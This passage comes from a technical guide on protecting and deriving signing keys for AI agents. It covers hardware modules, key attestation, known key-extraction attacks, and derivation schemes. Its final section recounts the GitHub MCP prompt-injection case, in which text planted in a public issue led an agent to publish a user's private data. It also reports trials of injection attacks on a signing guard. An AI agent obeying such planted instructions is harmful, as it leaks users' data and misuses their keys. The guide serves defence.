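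ML-DSA is more practical for domain keys, which sign all day. In November, Anthropic's researchers reported a new quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it does not break the standards, and NIST (2026) remains confident in them. The review group expects attacks to improve, and recommends the highest security level that an application can support, systems that can switch algorithms quickly, and hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. In a hybrid, the bank must require both signatures to be valid, or an attacker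 need only forge the weaker one.

The choice also depends on the hardware. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype signs with 2048-bit RSA or a 256-bit elliptic curve, and most TPMs already in computers support only those two families of algorithms. The company should check that a device can generate post-quantum keys before buying it for a root key meant to last ten years.

### How software uses a key it cannot read

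Most HSMs come with a library that follows PKCS#11, a standard set of functions for using keys in hardware. To sign a payment, the signing program opens a session with the device, logs in with a PIN and looks up the key labelled "payments". The device returns a handle, which is a number such as 7. The program sends back the handle and the data, and the device returns a signature. The handle contains no key material and means nothing outside the session.

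Because the functions are standard, a company can change devices without rewriting its software. Sambrook and Sovio switched from a software emulator to a real TPM by changing one library path. However, they had to design around the TPM library's lack of support for symmetric keys, which encrypt and decrypt with the same secret.

PKCS#11 also records rules for each key, including whether it may leave the device in encrypted form and which operations it may perform. Jolyon Clulow showed in 2003 that if one key has permission both to encrypt other keys for export and to decrypt ordinary data, an attacker can export a secret key encrypted under it and then use the device to decrypt the result, revealing the secret key without breaking any of these rules.

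The PIN is a weakness too, because anyone who has it can use it and the signing program has to keep it somewhere. A thief with access to the server and the PIN cannot extract the key but can use it there. Sambrook and Sovio warn against sharing one key between the agent's guarded signing tool and an ordinary program such as OpenSSH, since an agent that can run shell commands could then bypass the guard by getting signatures through the ordinary program. They recommend separate keys, or separate areas of the device with different PINs.

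### Certifying where a key was made

The company's software can ask the device whether a key is exportable, but the bank has only the company's word for the answer. For evidence that outsiders can check, the device has to sign a statement about the key. In a TPM this works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each TPM a unique endorsement key and signs a certificate for it.
2. The TPM creates an attestation key. A certificate issuer encrypts a random secret so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. A correct reply shows that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM.
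3. The TPM generates the payments key. It then uses the attestation key to sign a hash of the new public key and its attributes, together with a fresh number from the issuer.
4. The issuer checks the signatures and two attributes in particular. One, `sensitiveDataOrigin`, means that the TPM generated the secret itself. The other, `fixedTPM`, means that the key can never move to another TPM.

The issuer can then state in the payments key's certificate that the key is in hardware. Ganesan lists similar mechanisms on other platforms, including Apple's App Attest, Android key attestation and signed reports from TEEs. HSM makers have their own attestation formats.

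A key that can never leave its device cannot be backed up. This is fine for a domain key, because the company can certify a new one if the chip fails. For the root, the company usually needs an HSM that can copy encrypted keys to another HSM, and an accurate attestation from that device will list the key as exportable under encryption. A relying party that accepts only non-exportable keys would reject such a root. The company could instead create a second, non-exportable root at the same ceremony and register both public keys with the bank.

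### Comparing the devices

The prices and speeds below are rough, and apart from the TPM's speed, which Sambrook and Sovio measured, they reflect typical products.

| Device | Who controls it | Physical attacks | Signatures per second | Cost | Thousands of agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated HSM | The company | Better models erase their keys if someone opens the case | About ten for a plug-in device, thousands for a rack appliance | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Yes, with a shared appliance |
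| Cloud key service | The provider runs the HSMs, and the company sets the access rules | As for an HSM, inside a guarded building | Hundreds or more, up to a quota | A few dollars per key each month, plus a fee per signature | Yes |
| TPM | The computer's owner | Resists reading keys from the chip, but a separate chip has exposed wiring | About three with 2048-bit RSA | A few dollars, usually already paid | No, only a few per machine |
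| Secure enclave in a phone or laptop | The user, within the manufacturer's rules | Protects keys on a stolen device | Tens | Included in the device | No, but it suits a personal assistant |
| TEE | The server's operator, who should not be able to read its memory | Weak against someone with equipment attached to the memory | As fast as ordinary software | A small surcharge on a server | Yes |

Sambrook and Sovio found that a TPM can struggle to serve many agents. One 2048-bit RSA signature took about 341 milliseconds on their Infineon chip, compared with 1 millisecond in the software emulator. With five agents signing at once, requests took six seconds on average, but none failed. With 20 agents, 67 of 100 requests failed, nearly all because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while the requests were queued. The emulator completed the same test with an average wait of 0.17 seconds, but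 it has no tamper resistance. They tested only one TPM model, so the exact limits will differ on others, but manufacturers do not design TPMs for heavy traffic.

A company with thousands of agents can avoid this by giving each process its own short-lived key, in a TEE or ordinary memory, and using hardware only to certify those keys. If 5,000 processes renew their certificates every hour, the hardware makes about 1.4 signatures per second (5,000 / 3,600), however many requests the agents send. The short-lived keys are easier to steal, but they soon expire.

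Services can use Ganesan's scale of assurance levels in their access policies. The scale ranks a suitable TEE above a TPM because the TEE isolates the agent's code as well as the key. This doesn't matter for a root key, which needs no agent code beside it. A TEE also loses its memory when it shuts down, so a long-lived key has to be encrypted and stored elsewhere. For the purchasing agent, a small HSM in a safe could hold the root key, and a cloud key service could hold the intermediate and domain keys.

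### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers often look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test a product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificate. The standard has four levels:

- **Level 1** requires approved algorithms and working self-tests, with no special physical protection. Pure software can pass.
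- **Level 2** adds evidence of tampering, such as seals, and separate roles for users and administrators.
- **Level 3** requires the device to identify individual operators and to erase unprotected secrets if someone opens its covers.
- **Level 4** requires a protective envelope that detects intrusion from any direction, and defences against abnormal voltage and temperature.

The certificate applies only to particular hardware and firmware versions in an approved configuration, so an update can leave the device outside its coverage. The certificate also doesn't cover the program that sends requests to the device, so an HSM certified at level 4 will still sign a fraudulent payment for someone with a valid login. Coverage of side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing or radio emissions, is limited too. The standard has a section on them, but NIST had not approved any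 test metrics for it when the standard took effect.

### Certified devices that failed

Researchers have extracted keys from certified hardware several times. The best-known cases came from mistakes in the manufacturers' cryptographic code.

In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues published ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated RSA keys. To save time, the chips' library built every prime in the form

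p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes. For a 2048-bit key, each secret prime has 1,024 bits, but M accounts for about 970 of them, so k has only about 54. This structure let an attacker factor the public key far faster than normal. The researchers estimated a worst case of about 140 processor-years for a 2048-bit key, which cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent, and under $100 for a 1024-bit key. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The chips had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and Common Criteria, an international scheme. ROCA is also the main argument against relying on a device's own key generation, because people who had generated their keys in sound software and imported them were safe. Importing gives up the proof of origin, so for most companies it is better to generate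 the key on the device and test the public key for known flaws at the ceremony.

TPM-FAIL, which Daniel Moghimi and colleagues published in 2019, recovered private keys from Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip by timing their signatures. Each signature uses a secret random number r. In the Schnorr equation s = r + ex, s and e are public, so anyone who learns r can calculate the private key as x = (s − r)/e. The related ECDSA system has the same weakness. Both products signed slightly faster when r was small, so the researchers could time many signatures, collect partial information about many values of r, and combine it to find x. On a local Intel machine this took between 4 and 20 minutes, depending on the attacker's level of access. Across a network, against a VPN server, it took about five hours. Both products had security certificates, and both companies issued fixes.

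In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, which described another flaw in Infineon's library. ECDSA divides by a secret random number, and the time the library took to do this varied with the number. Roche measured the timing differences from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used them to recover the key. The attack needs a few minutes of physical access, an opened case and roughly $11,000 of equipment. The flaw went undetected for about 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations. It affected older YubiKeys, which are widely used login devices, and the small YubiHSM 2. Owners could not update a YubiKey's firmware, so they had to replace the device to remove the flaw.

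In 2025 the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, disclosed a less serious bug in its reference code. The code could read past the end of a memory buffer, which might let a local attacker read data from the TPM or crash it. Several manufacturers had built that code into their products, so the bug affected all of them.

Keeping the root key offline prevents some of these attacks, because nobody can time its signatures over a network. It doesn't protect against ROCA, which requires only the public key. A backup on an identical device doesn't help either, because it holds the same flawed key. If the company registers a second root key, it should generate that key on another manufacturer's device.

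### Splitting the backup among custodians

A person who holds the only complete backup of the root key could lose it or use it to impersonate the company. Adi Shamir's secret sharing scheme, published in 1979, divides a secret among several people so that any group of a chosen size can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The company picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

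f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The custodians receive the points f(1) = 16, f(2) = 21 = 4 and f(3) = 26 = 9. If the first and third meet, they can find the slope:

(9 − 16) / (3 − 1) = −7/2 = 10/2 = 5 (mod 17)

The secret is then f(0) = 16 − 5 = 11. The first custodian knows only that the line passes through (1, 16). For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope fits that point, so the share gives the custodian no information about the secret. To require three custodians instead of two, the company would use a parabola.

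Real systems use a prime of 256 bits or so, and usually split the key that encrypts the backup, storing each share on a smart card. The custodians should keep their cards in different places, and the company has to replace the shares when a custodian leaves. The device that combines the shares holds the whole secret at that moment, so the custodians should insert their cards directly into an HSM rather than a laptop.

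Threshold signing avoids that moment by never assembling the key. The first and third custodians' shares, x₁ and x₃, combine into the private key as x = 10x₁ + 8x₃ (mod 17). With the shares above, this gives 160 + 72 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17. To make a Schnorr signature, each custodian's device picks its own random number, r₁ or r₃. The devices publish R₁ = r₁G and R₃ = r₃G, add them to get R, and hash R, the public key and the message to get e. They then calculate

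s₁ = r₁ + 10ex₁ and s₃ = r₃ + 8ex₃

The sum s₁ + s₃ equals r + ex, where r = r₁ + r₃. The pair (R, s₁ + s₃) is therefore an ordinary signature, and the bank cannot tell that two devices made it. This simple version is unsafe if a dishonest custodian chooses a random number after seeing the others' values. FROST, a protocol that the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, adds a step to prevent this. The custodians' devices can also create their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists.

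Threshold signing works here because partial Schnorr signatures can be added together to make a complete one. Hash-based signatures lack this property, so a company that chooses SLH-DSA for its root can split the key's backup but has no practical way to sign in parts. It can instead create three independent root keys and ask relying parties to accept a certificate only if two of the three have signed it. This works with any algorithm and lets the company use devices from different manufacturers, but it makes certificates larger and requires the bank's software to enforce the rule.

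## Deriving a separate key for each domain

With its root key in a safe, the company still has to create the purchasing agent's three domain keys, for payments, supplier email and code publishing. It can derive all three from a root secret, which always produces the same keys, or it can generate three independent keys and use the root key to sign a certificate for each. People call both arrangements a key hierarchy, but they differ in what the company has to back up and what a thief gains.

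### Computed keys and certified keys

| | Computed from a root secret | Generated independently and certified |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | One secret and a list of labels restore every key | The company backs up each key, or replaces it if it is lost |
| Revocation | The company has to tell every relying party that has the public key on file | The company revokes the certificate, and relying parties that check its status reject the key |
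| Public proof of the relationship | Usually none, because the public keys look unrelated | Anyone with the root's public key can check the certificate |
| Damage if the root leaks | The thief has every domain key | The thief can certify fake keys but does not have the real ones |

The last row matters most for payments. If the company computed its keys from the root, a thief who copies the root can sign transfers with the payments key the bank has on file, and the bank sees nothing unusual. The thief can also read old supplier emails if the email key decrypts them. If the company instead certified independent keys with the root, the thief has to present a new payments key and certificate. A bank that accepts only registered keys would refuse the new key, and the old emails would stay private.

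The company can also derive its keys from a root secret and then certify them. Outsiders can check that the keys are related, and one backup of the secret restores them all, but a leak of the secret still exposes every key. The root key from the key ceremony should only sign certificates, so a company that wants derived keys should create a separate secret for derivation.

### Computing the three keys with HKDF

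HKDF, the function that Suzuki used to turn a private key into network weights, is a standard way to compute keys. It is built on HMAC, which hashes a message m together with a secret key K:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ b) | H((K ⊕ a) | m))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, a and b are fixed byte patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and | joins strings end to end. Nobody can predict the result without K.

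Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, define two steps. The first, extract, condenses the root secret into a pseudorandom key, PRK:

PRK = HMAC(salt, root secret)

The salt is a random value that the company can publish and reuse, as long as an attacker cannot choose it. If there is none, HKDF uses zeros. The second step, expand, produces as many bytes as the company needs, in blocks:

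T(1) = HMAC(PRK, label | 1)

T(2) = HMAC(PRK, T(1) | label | 2)

T(3) = HMAC(PRK, T(2) | label | 3)

The number at the end of each line is a single byte, so HKDF can output at most 255 blocks, or 8,160 bytes with SHA-256. The label, which the standard calls "info", identifies the key's purpose.

Extraction is for secrets that are unpredictable but not uniformly random, such as the shared value from a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Krawczyk and Eronen advise against skipping extraction for this value, which has mathematical structure. A root secret taken straight from a good random number generator can go directly into the expand step.

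For the purchasing agent, the company might use these labels:

| Domain | Label |
|---|---|
| Payments | `purchasing/payments/ML-DSA-87/v1` |
| Supplier email | `purchasing/supplier-email/ML-DSA-87/v1` |
| Code publishing | `purchasing/code-publishing/ML-DSA-87/v1` |

Each key needs 32 bytes, which is exactly one SHA-256 block, so the payments seed is

HMAC(PRK, "purchasing/payments/ML-DSA-87/v1" | 1)

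ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature system suggested earlier for domain keys, generates its key pair from a 32-byte seed. The label includes the algorithm's name so that two algorithms never share a seed. The company can move to an unrelated key by changing the version number from v1 to v2.

Labels have to be unambiguous. If a program joins the domain name and an index number directly, domain "code" with index 11 and domain "code1" with index 1 both become "code11" and get the same key. Putting a slash between the fields prevents this as long as no field contains a slash. Writing each field's length in front of it, as in "4:code2:11" and "5:code11:1", works for any field.

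A leaked domain key reveals neither the root nor the other domain keys if HMAC is a pseudorandom function, meaning that nobody without the secret key can tell its outputs from random strings. Someone who could work back from the payments key to PRK could compute the email key and recognise it among random strings, which contradicts the assumption. Cryptographers have not proved that HMAC with SHA-256 has this property, but they know of no practical attack on it.

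The root secret must also be too unpredictable to guess, and people break this condition more easily. If the company made its root secret from a password, an attacker could guess a password, compute the payments key from it, and compare the public half with the one in the company's certificate. The attacker could do this without a leaked key or any contact with the company. Krawczyk and Eronen point out that extraction cannot add unpredictability and HKDF has no mechanism to slow down guessing. Deriving a key from a password requires a deliberately slow function instead.

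### Computing public keys without the private key

With HKDF, only someone who has the root secret can work out the next public key, which is inconvenient if a less trusted machine needs to produce public keys. *BIP 32* (Wuille, 2012) gives the example of an online shop whose web server needs a fresh Bitcoin address for every order but should not have the private keys needed to spend the money. An auditor could use the BIP 32 method to compute the public key of every copy of an agent and check its signatures, without being able to sign anything.

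BIP-32 attaches a 32-byte value called a chain code, c, to each key pair. To compute child number i from a parent with private key k and public key K = kG, the software first calculates 64 bytes. A normal child uses the parent's public key:

I = HMAC-SHA512(c, K | i)

A hardened child uses the private key:

I = HMAC-SHA512(c, 0 | k | i)

The left half of I, read as a number, is the offset t. The right half becomes the child's own chain code, so the child can have children too. The child's private key is

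kᵢ = k + t (mod n)

where n is the number of points that G generates. Each parent can have 2³¹ normal children and 2³¹ hardened ones.

The public key of a normal child is

Kᵢ = (k + t)G = K + tG

Someone who has only K and c can calculate t and therefore Kᵢ. Wuille calls the pair (K, c) an extended public key. It can't be used to derive hardened children, because calculating their offsets requires k.

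### How one leaked child reveals the parent

The addition that makes normal children useful also makes them dangerous. An attacker who has the extended public key can calculate t. If the attacker then steals one normal child's private key, subtraction gives the parent:

k = kᵢ − t (mod n)

As a small example modulo 101, suppose the parent key is 37 and the offset is 88. The child key is 37 + 88 = 125, which is 24 modulo 101. The attacker recovers the parent key by calculating 24 − 88 = −64, which is 37 modulo 101. An attacker who doesn't know the child's index can try each index in turn until the resulting public key matches the child's.

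Suppose the company had made its three domain keys normal children of one parent and given the parent's extended public key to an auditor. A thief who copied the auditor's file and stole the code publishing key could then calculate the parent's private key, and from it the payments key and any other child of that parent, including hardened ones. With the same file, a stolen key several levels below the parent would also be enough if every level in between were normal.

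Hardened children were added to BIP-32 in April 2013, 14 months after the first version, to reduce this risk. Wuille uses them at the account level of the standard wallet, so a key leaked from one account cannot expose the master key or another account. *Hierarchical deterministic Bitcoin wallets that tolerate key leakage* found the same weakness in every such wallet at the time. It proposes a design that stays secure if a limited number of child keys leak, but requires a larger master public key.

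For an agent, the company should use hardened derivation at the domain level, and normal child keys only within a domain where it accepts that one leaked key may expose the rest. BIP-32 is also tied to secp256k1, one of the 256-bit curves now under suspicion. The standard post-quantum signature systems have no way to add an offset to a public key, so a company that moves to them can no longer derive child public keys from a parent public key, though it can still derive keys with HKDF.

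### Why Ed25519 schemes use only hardened derivation

BIP-32 derives keys by addition, which does not suit Ed25519, a fast and widely used elliptic-curve signature system. An Ed25519 private key is a 32-byte seed. To sign, software hashes the seed with SHA-512, takes half of the result, and forces certain bits to fixed values, a step called clamping. Clearing the lowest three bits makes the number a multiple of 8, which guards against attacks that exploit the curve's group of points, whose size is 8 times a large prime. Setting one of the high bits prevents some implementations from leaking information through timing.

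Adding an offset to the clamped number causes two problems. Nobody can find a seed that hashes to the sum, so a library that accepts only seeds cannot use the child key. The sum may also lack the bit pattern that clamping produces, and a library that clamps it again before signing would use a private key that doesn't match the child's public key.

SLIP-0010, a standard that extends BIP-32 to other curves, avoids the addition. For Ed25519, it uses the left half of the HMAC output as the child's seed and permits only hardened children. Oasis' *ADR 0008* (2021), which records how a blockchain network chose its key scheme, adopted this standard after planning to use another. It notes the drawback that nobody can monitor a whole wallet from one public key.

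*BIP32-Ed25519*, by Khovratovich and Law, keeps normal children by multiplying a shorter offset by 8, so that adding it leaves the fixed bits unchanged for up to 2²⁰ levels of children. The software has to sign with the clamped number instead of a seed. Oasis relays a warning from Jeff Burdges of the Web3 Foundation that an attacker might recover a key if the library clamps before signing and the attacker can send many small payments to very deep levels. The design's depth limit should prevent this, but Oasis says no implementation enforces it.

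Oasis also found that the design came without reference code or test values, and that programmers wrote incompatible versions that compute different keys from the same seed. A backup is useful only with software that repeats the original calculation exactly, so the company should record its labels, algorithms and some test results with the secret.

Ed25519 is restricted to hardened keys largely because of its seed format. Blockdaemon's *EdDSA Key Derivation* describes a commercial key-management product that generates the signing number directly, in shares, without a seed. The product can therefore offer normal (non-hardened) child keys for Ed25519.

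### The key hierarchy in a TPM

A TPM combines the two constructions. Each chip holds a few random values called primary seeds, including one for the manufacturer's endorsement key and one for the computer's owner. Software sends the chip a template that lists an algorithm, the key's permitted uses and an optional label. The chip computes a primary key from the seed and the template. The same seed and template always give the same key, so the chip can discard the key and compute it again after a restart.

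Keys below that level are independent. When software requests a payments key under a primary key, the TPM generates it at random, encrypts the private half with a secret belonging to the parent, and returns the encrypted file, called a wrapped key. The software stores this file on disk and loads it into the chip whenever it needs a signature. This lets a chip with room for only a few keys use hundreds, although the slow signing that Sambrook and Sovio measured still limits how many agents can work at once.

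Only the original TPM can decrypt a key file, so a stolen copy is useless on another machine, and so are the company's own backups. If an administrator clears the TPM, the chip replaces the owner's seed, and no copy of the old files will load again. Wrapping gives the bank no proof about the key, so the payments key still needs a certificate and any attestation the bank requires.

### DICE, where the software determines the keys

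The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is another standard from the Trusted Computing Group, intended partly for devices too small to include a TPM. It computes a device's keys from the software that the device starts. The hardware holds a secret u that only the first boot code can read. That code hashes the next program, computes a secret for it, and locks u until the next restart. Each program then does the same for the one after it:

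s₁ = HMAC(u, H(bootloader))

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, H(operating system))

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, H(agent program))

Each program also has to erase or hide its own secret before starting the next one. If someone alters the operating system, s₂ and s₃ both change, so the altered machine cannot produce the old keys, whether or not the bootloader identifies the change as an attack.

Outsiders cannot check these secrets directly, so each stage computes a signing key from its secret and certifies the next stage's public key together with the hash of its code. A relying party can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the agent program.

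A flaw in an early program endangers everything that loads after it. An attacker who takes over the bootloader learns s₁ and can compute the keys of any later software, including the genuine versions. But a corrected bootloader has a different hash and so receives a new s₁, which the attacker cannot calculate without u. AMD's attestation keys rely on a related hash chain based on firmware versions. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed at the top of that chain from one generation of processors.

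Legitimate updates change the keys too. If the company used s₃ to compute the payments key, every new release of the agent program would need a new certificate and could not read anything the old release had encrypted with its own key. A DICE key therefore works better as evidence of which software is running than as a lasting name for the agent.

### ACE-GF and AESP

Two related designs apply computed keys to AI agents. Jian Sheng Wang, who wrote both, posted the first version of ACE-GF in November 2025 and AESP in March 2026. Wang (2026), in *ACE-GF*, sets out to give an agent a permanent root without keeping a master secret in storage:

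1. The software picks a random 256-bit root.
2. It turns a passphrase and a random salt into an encryption key with Argon2id, a function designed to be slow and to need a lot of memory.
3. It encrypts the root, stores the encrypted file and the salt, and erases the root from memory.
4. When the agent needs its keys, the software decrypts the root, computes the keys with HKDF, and erases the root again.

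Changing the passphrase encrypts the same root again, so the agent's public keys stay the same. A new algorithm needs only a new label.

The claim to have removed the stored master secret is somewhat overstated, because the encrypted file and the passphrase together are equivalent to one. Keeping them separate helps when a person types in the passphrase. But an agent that restarts unattended has to get the passphrase from its own server or another service, and a thief who obtains both the file and the passphrase has every key. Wang compares ACE-GF favourably with HSMs because an HSM stores a master secret permanently. However, an HSM keeps that secret out of the server's memory, while ACE-GF puts the root there each time it computes keys, unless the whole process runs in a TEE.

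The paper gives informal arguments for two security claims and leaves formal proofs to future work. The first is that a leaked domain key does not expose the others, which follows from HKDF. The second is that the encrypted file hides the root from anyone who cannot guess the passphrase. If the passphrase has μ bits of unpredictability, an attacker who makes q guesses has about a q/2^μ chance of success. With 40 bits and a million guesses per second, trying every possibility takes about 13 days.

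ACE-GF's reference software uses a weaker format that fits the encrypted root into 24 words. The words leave no room for a random salt, so an attacker can test each guess against every stolen phrase at once. With 1,000 stolen phrases, the attacker is up to 1,000 times more likely to open at least one. The format also starts from only 128 random bits.

The root remains a single point of failure, as Wang acknowledges. If someone else sees the root, changing the passphrase does not help, and the owner has to create a new identity and move everything to it. An old copy of the encrypted file also still opens with the old passphrase, so the owner has to destroy either the old copy or the old passphrase.

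In *AESP*, Wang (2026) builds a payment system on ACE-GF. The system derives each agent's key from the human owner's root and the agent's number, and uses the SHA-256 hash of the public key as the agent's identifier. Outsiders cannot see that an agent's key comes from the owner's root, so the owner also signs a certificate containing the agent's public key, its capabilities, a spending limit and an expiry date. Agents can have sub-agents up to five levels deep, and the owner must sign a certificate for each sub-agent.

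The software checks every payment against the owner's rules before signing. Wang's AESP paper hypothesises that these checks will block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions, interfere with at most 5% of legitimate ones, and typically add less than 200 milliseconds. It describes an experiment with 1,500 artificial requests but reports no results. The software passes 208 tests, which show that the code behaves as designed in those cases but are little evidence of how it would withstand an attacker. The checks also protect the owner only if an agent cannot reach the signing functions without going through them.

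In AESP, a thief who has the owner's 24 words and passphrase can compute the keys of every agent. The certificates don't reduce this damage, because they certify the stolen keys. By default, AESP also gives Argon2id only 4 MB of memory so that it runs in a browser, which lets an attacker guess the passphrase faster. For a company, independent keys in hardware are safer than either design. ACE-GF makes more sense for someone who has no HSM and wants to restore a personal assistant's keys on a new computer.

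### How finely to divide the domains

Deriving another key takes almost no computation, but each key also needs a certificate, a mandate and a place in the bank's or supplier's records. If the company runs two copies of the purchasing agent, each with one key for each of the three domains, it has six keys to manage. If each copy instead had a separate email key for each of the company's 40 suppliers, the total would be 84.

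A separate key is worthwhile if the company might want to revoke it alone, or if its theft would do a different kind of damage. Payments, email and code publishing clearly qualify. Signing and decrypting email should also use separate keys, because the company can replace a lost signing key but needs a backup of the decryption key to read old messages.

Separate domain keys protect little if one program holds them all. An attacker who takes over a server that computes domain keys on demand gets the root secret and every key derived from it. The company should compute the keys elsewhere and install each one only where the agent needs it, preferably behind a different login.

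### Whether the device can compute the keys

An HSM does little to protect a root secret if software has to extract the secret to compute the domain keys. The HSM should therefore derive the keys itself, but support for this is uneven. Thales' Luna HSMs support BIP-32 and SLIP-0010 inside the device, but Thales' *SLIP 10* specifies that both work only if the administrator permits algorithms that FIPS does not approve. To use either one, a company that bought the HSM for its FIPS certificate would have to leave the configuration that the certificate covers.

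Thales also strongly recommends hiding the chain code from unauthorised users. Ed25519 keys made with SLIP-0010 cannot be copied to a device with firmware older than version 7.8.7. The backup test at the key ceremony would reveal an incompatible device.

The PKCS#11 standard includes HKDF, but devices typically use it to make symmetric keys and may be unable to turn the output into a signing key internally. If the company computes a key outside the device and imports it, the device cannot attest that it generated the key. Independent keys avoid both problems, because almost any device can generate a key pair and the root only has to sign a certificate. They are the better choice for the purchasing agent, which needs just a few domain keys and can replace a lost signing key.

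### Whether observers can link the keys

Public keys derived with HKDF look unrelated to anyone who doesn't have the root secret. BIP-32 public keys do too, except to someone with the extended public key, who can compute every normal child key and recognise it. Certificates reveal the connection, since anyone who sees two of them can tell that the same root or intermediate key signed both.

The purchasing agent gives its company's name to the bank and the suppliers, so linking its keys would reveal little. Linkability matters more for an agent that represents a private person, whose doctor and employer should not be able to match records through a shared key. That person could use a separate key for each service and avoid sending the services certificates from the same personal root.

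Behaviour can still link the keys. AESP can use a new blockchain address for every transaction, and the addresses reveal no connection to each other. But the owner eventually collects the money in one main account, and each transfer publicly links an address to that account. Wang acknowledges in the AESP paper that the addresses stay unlinked only until these transfers. The software varies its usual four-hour interval by up to 30% and shuffles the order of the transfers, which obscures their timing but not their destination.

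Sometimes the owner wants to prove to one service that two unlinked keys are both theirs. The owner can use each key to sign a statement that names the other. Both signatures are necessary, because otherwise anyone could claim a stranger's key as their own. The service can share the statements, so the owner has to trust it to keep them private.

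## Deciding what the agent's keys may sign

Keeping the payments key in an HSM stops a thief from copying it, but the purchasing agent can still misuse it. Suppose a supplier's email contains an instruction to pay €4,000 to a new account, and the agent follows it. The signature request comes from the usual program with the usual login, and the HSM receives only a key handle and the data to be signed. Nothing in the request shows whether the instruction to pay came from the company or from the email.

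This is the confused-deputy problem, in which someone tricks a component with legitimate authority into using it for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem and describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler could also write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. One user entered the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. An AI agent may take instructions from any text it reads, whereas the compiler took only a program and a file name from its users.

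### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the problem using GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read and change a user's code repositories. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. They posted an issue, a report that anyone can file, on the public repository. In it they complained that the game's author deserved more recognition, and told the reader to look through the author's other repositories and write about the author. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and put what it found, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America, in a public pull request (a proposed code change).

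Nobody stole any real data, and the MCP server had no bug. The agent's token covered every repository the user could access, so all the requests GitHub received were valid. A hardware key with the same permissions would have allowed the same leak. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison names three conditions that make such a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The purchasing agent meets all three through email alone.

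GitHub's later changes address parts of the problem. In August GitHub (2025) began blocking tool calls that contain exposed secrets such as API keys, but warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, which would include a salary. In December GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from issues by default, although the text in the demonstration was visible. It also added an optional Lockdown mode that withholds content from people without permission to change the repository. That should keep a stranger's issue away from the agent, but it also prevents the agent from helping with bug reports from the public. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. The company could apply a similar rule to email, so that an agent that has opened one supplier's messages cannot write to another supplier in the same session.

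### Five layers in front of the key

Sambrook and Sovio's design puts a separate program between the agent and the hardware. A request has to pass through five layers:

1. **Registration.** The operator registers the agent in advance, with a list of the operations it may request.
2. **Session.** Each conversation starts with a single-use key exchange and gets its own encrypted token. The token holds the user's exact request, a limit on signatures and an expiry time.
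3. **Fixed rules.** The program checks the operation, the signature limit and, if the operator has registered one, the hash of the document. It also flags any session in which the agent has fetched a web page.
4. **Review.** An AI model compares the requested action with the user's original request and can block it. The program then asks a person to decide if the session has a flag, the model is unsure, or the operator registered no hash.
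5. **Hardware.** The device signs.

The agent has no access to the tools that register hashes and approve requests, so injected text cannot make it approve its own work.

The hash gives the strongest protection, but the operator can only register the hash of a document that already exists. Suppose a developer has reviewed a new version of the company's price-list package and wants the purchasing agent to publish it. The developer registers the file's hash before the agent reads anything from outside, and the program then signs only that file. If the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug in the package, the fix doesn't exist yet, so a person has to review the result. The AI check proved unreliable in testing, so the guarantee depends on either a hash registered in advance or a person's decision.

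Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending the idea to payments by committing to the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The purchasing company could take both from its purchase order. It would have to compare those two fields rather than a hash of the whole message, because the bank's challenge is new each time. Similarly, a Git commit (the record of a change) includes a timestamp and a reference to the previous commit, neither of which the operator can know in advance. The prototype therefore signs only the files and the commit message, and Git cannot verify that signature without further development.

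### What the trials measured

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design on three models that tend to follow injected instructions, and told the models to obey everything they read. They ran 12 attack scenarios on each model, four times with the protections and four times without, for a total of 144 trials in each condition.

| Attacker's goal | Successes without the protections | Successes with them |
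|---|---|---|
| Get a signature on a different document | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Get an extra signature before the main task | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

The first two rows are direct evidence that confining a key does not prevent misuse. The key was in the keystore (a software emulator of an HSM) in both conditions, but attackers still obtained 18 signatures in 108 unprotected trials. For the third goal, the unprotected agent could open a file containing a key, while the protected setup had no such file.

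The zeros follow almost automatically from the design, since a different document has a different hash and an agent can't read a file that doesn't exist. They show that the program enforced its rules correctly when the operator had always registered a hash. The hash check also blocked attacks that hid instructions in a tool's description instead of a document, because it depends only on what the agent asks to sign.

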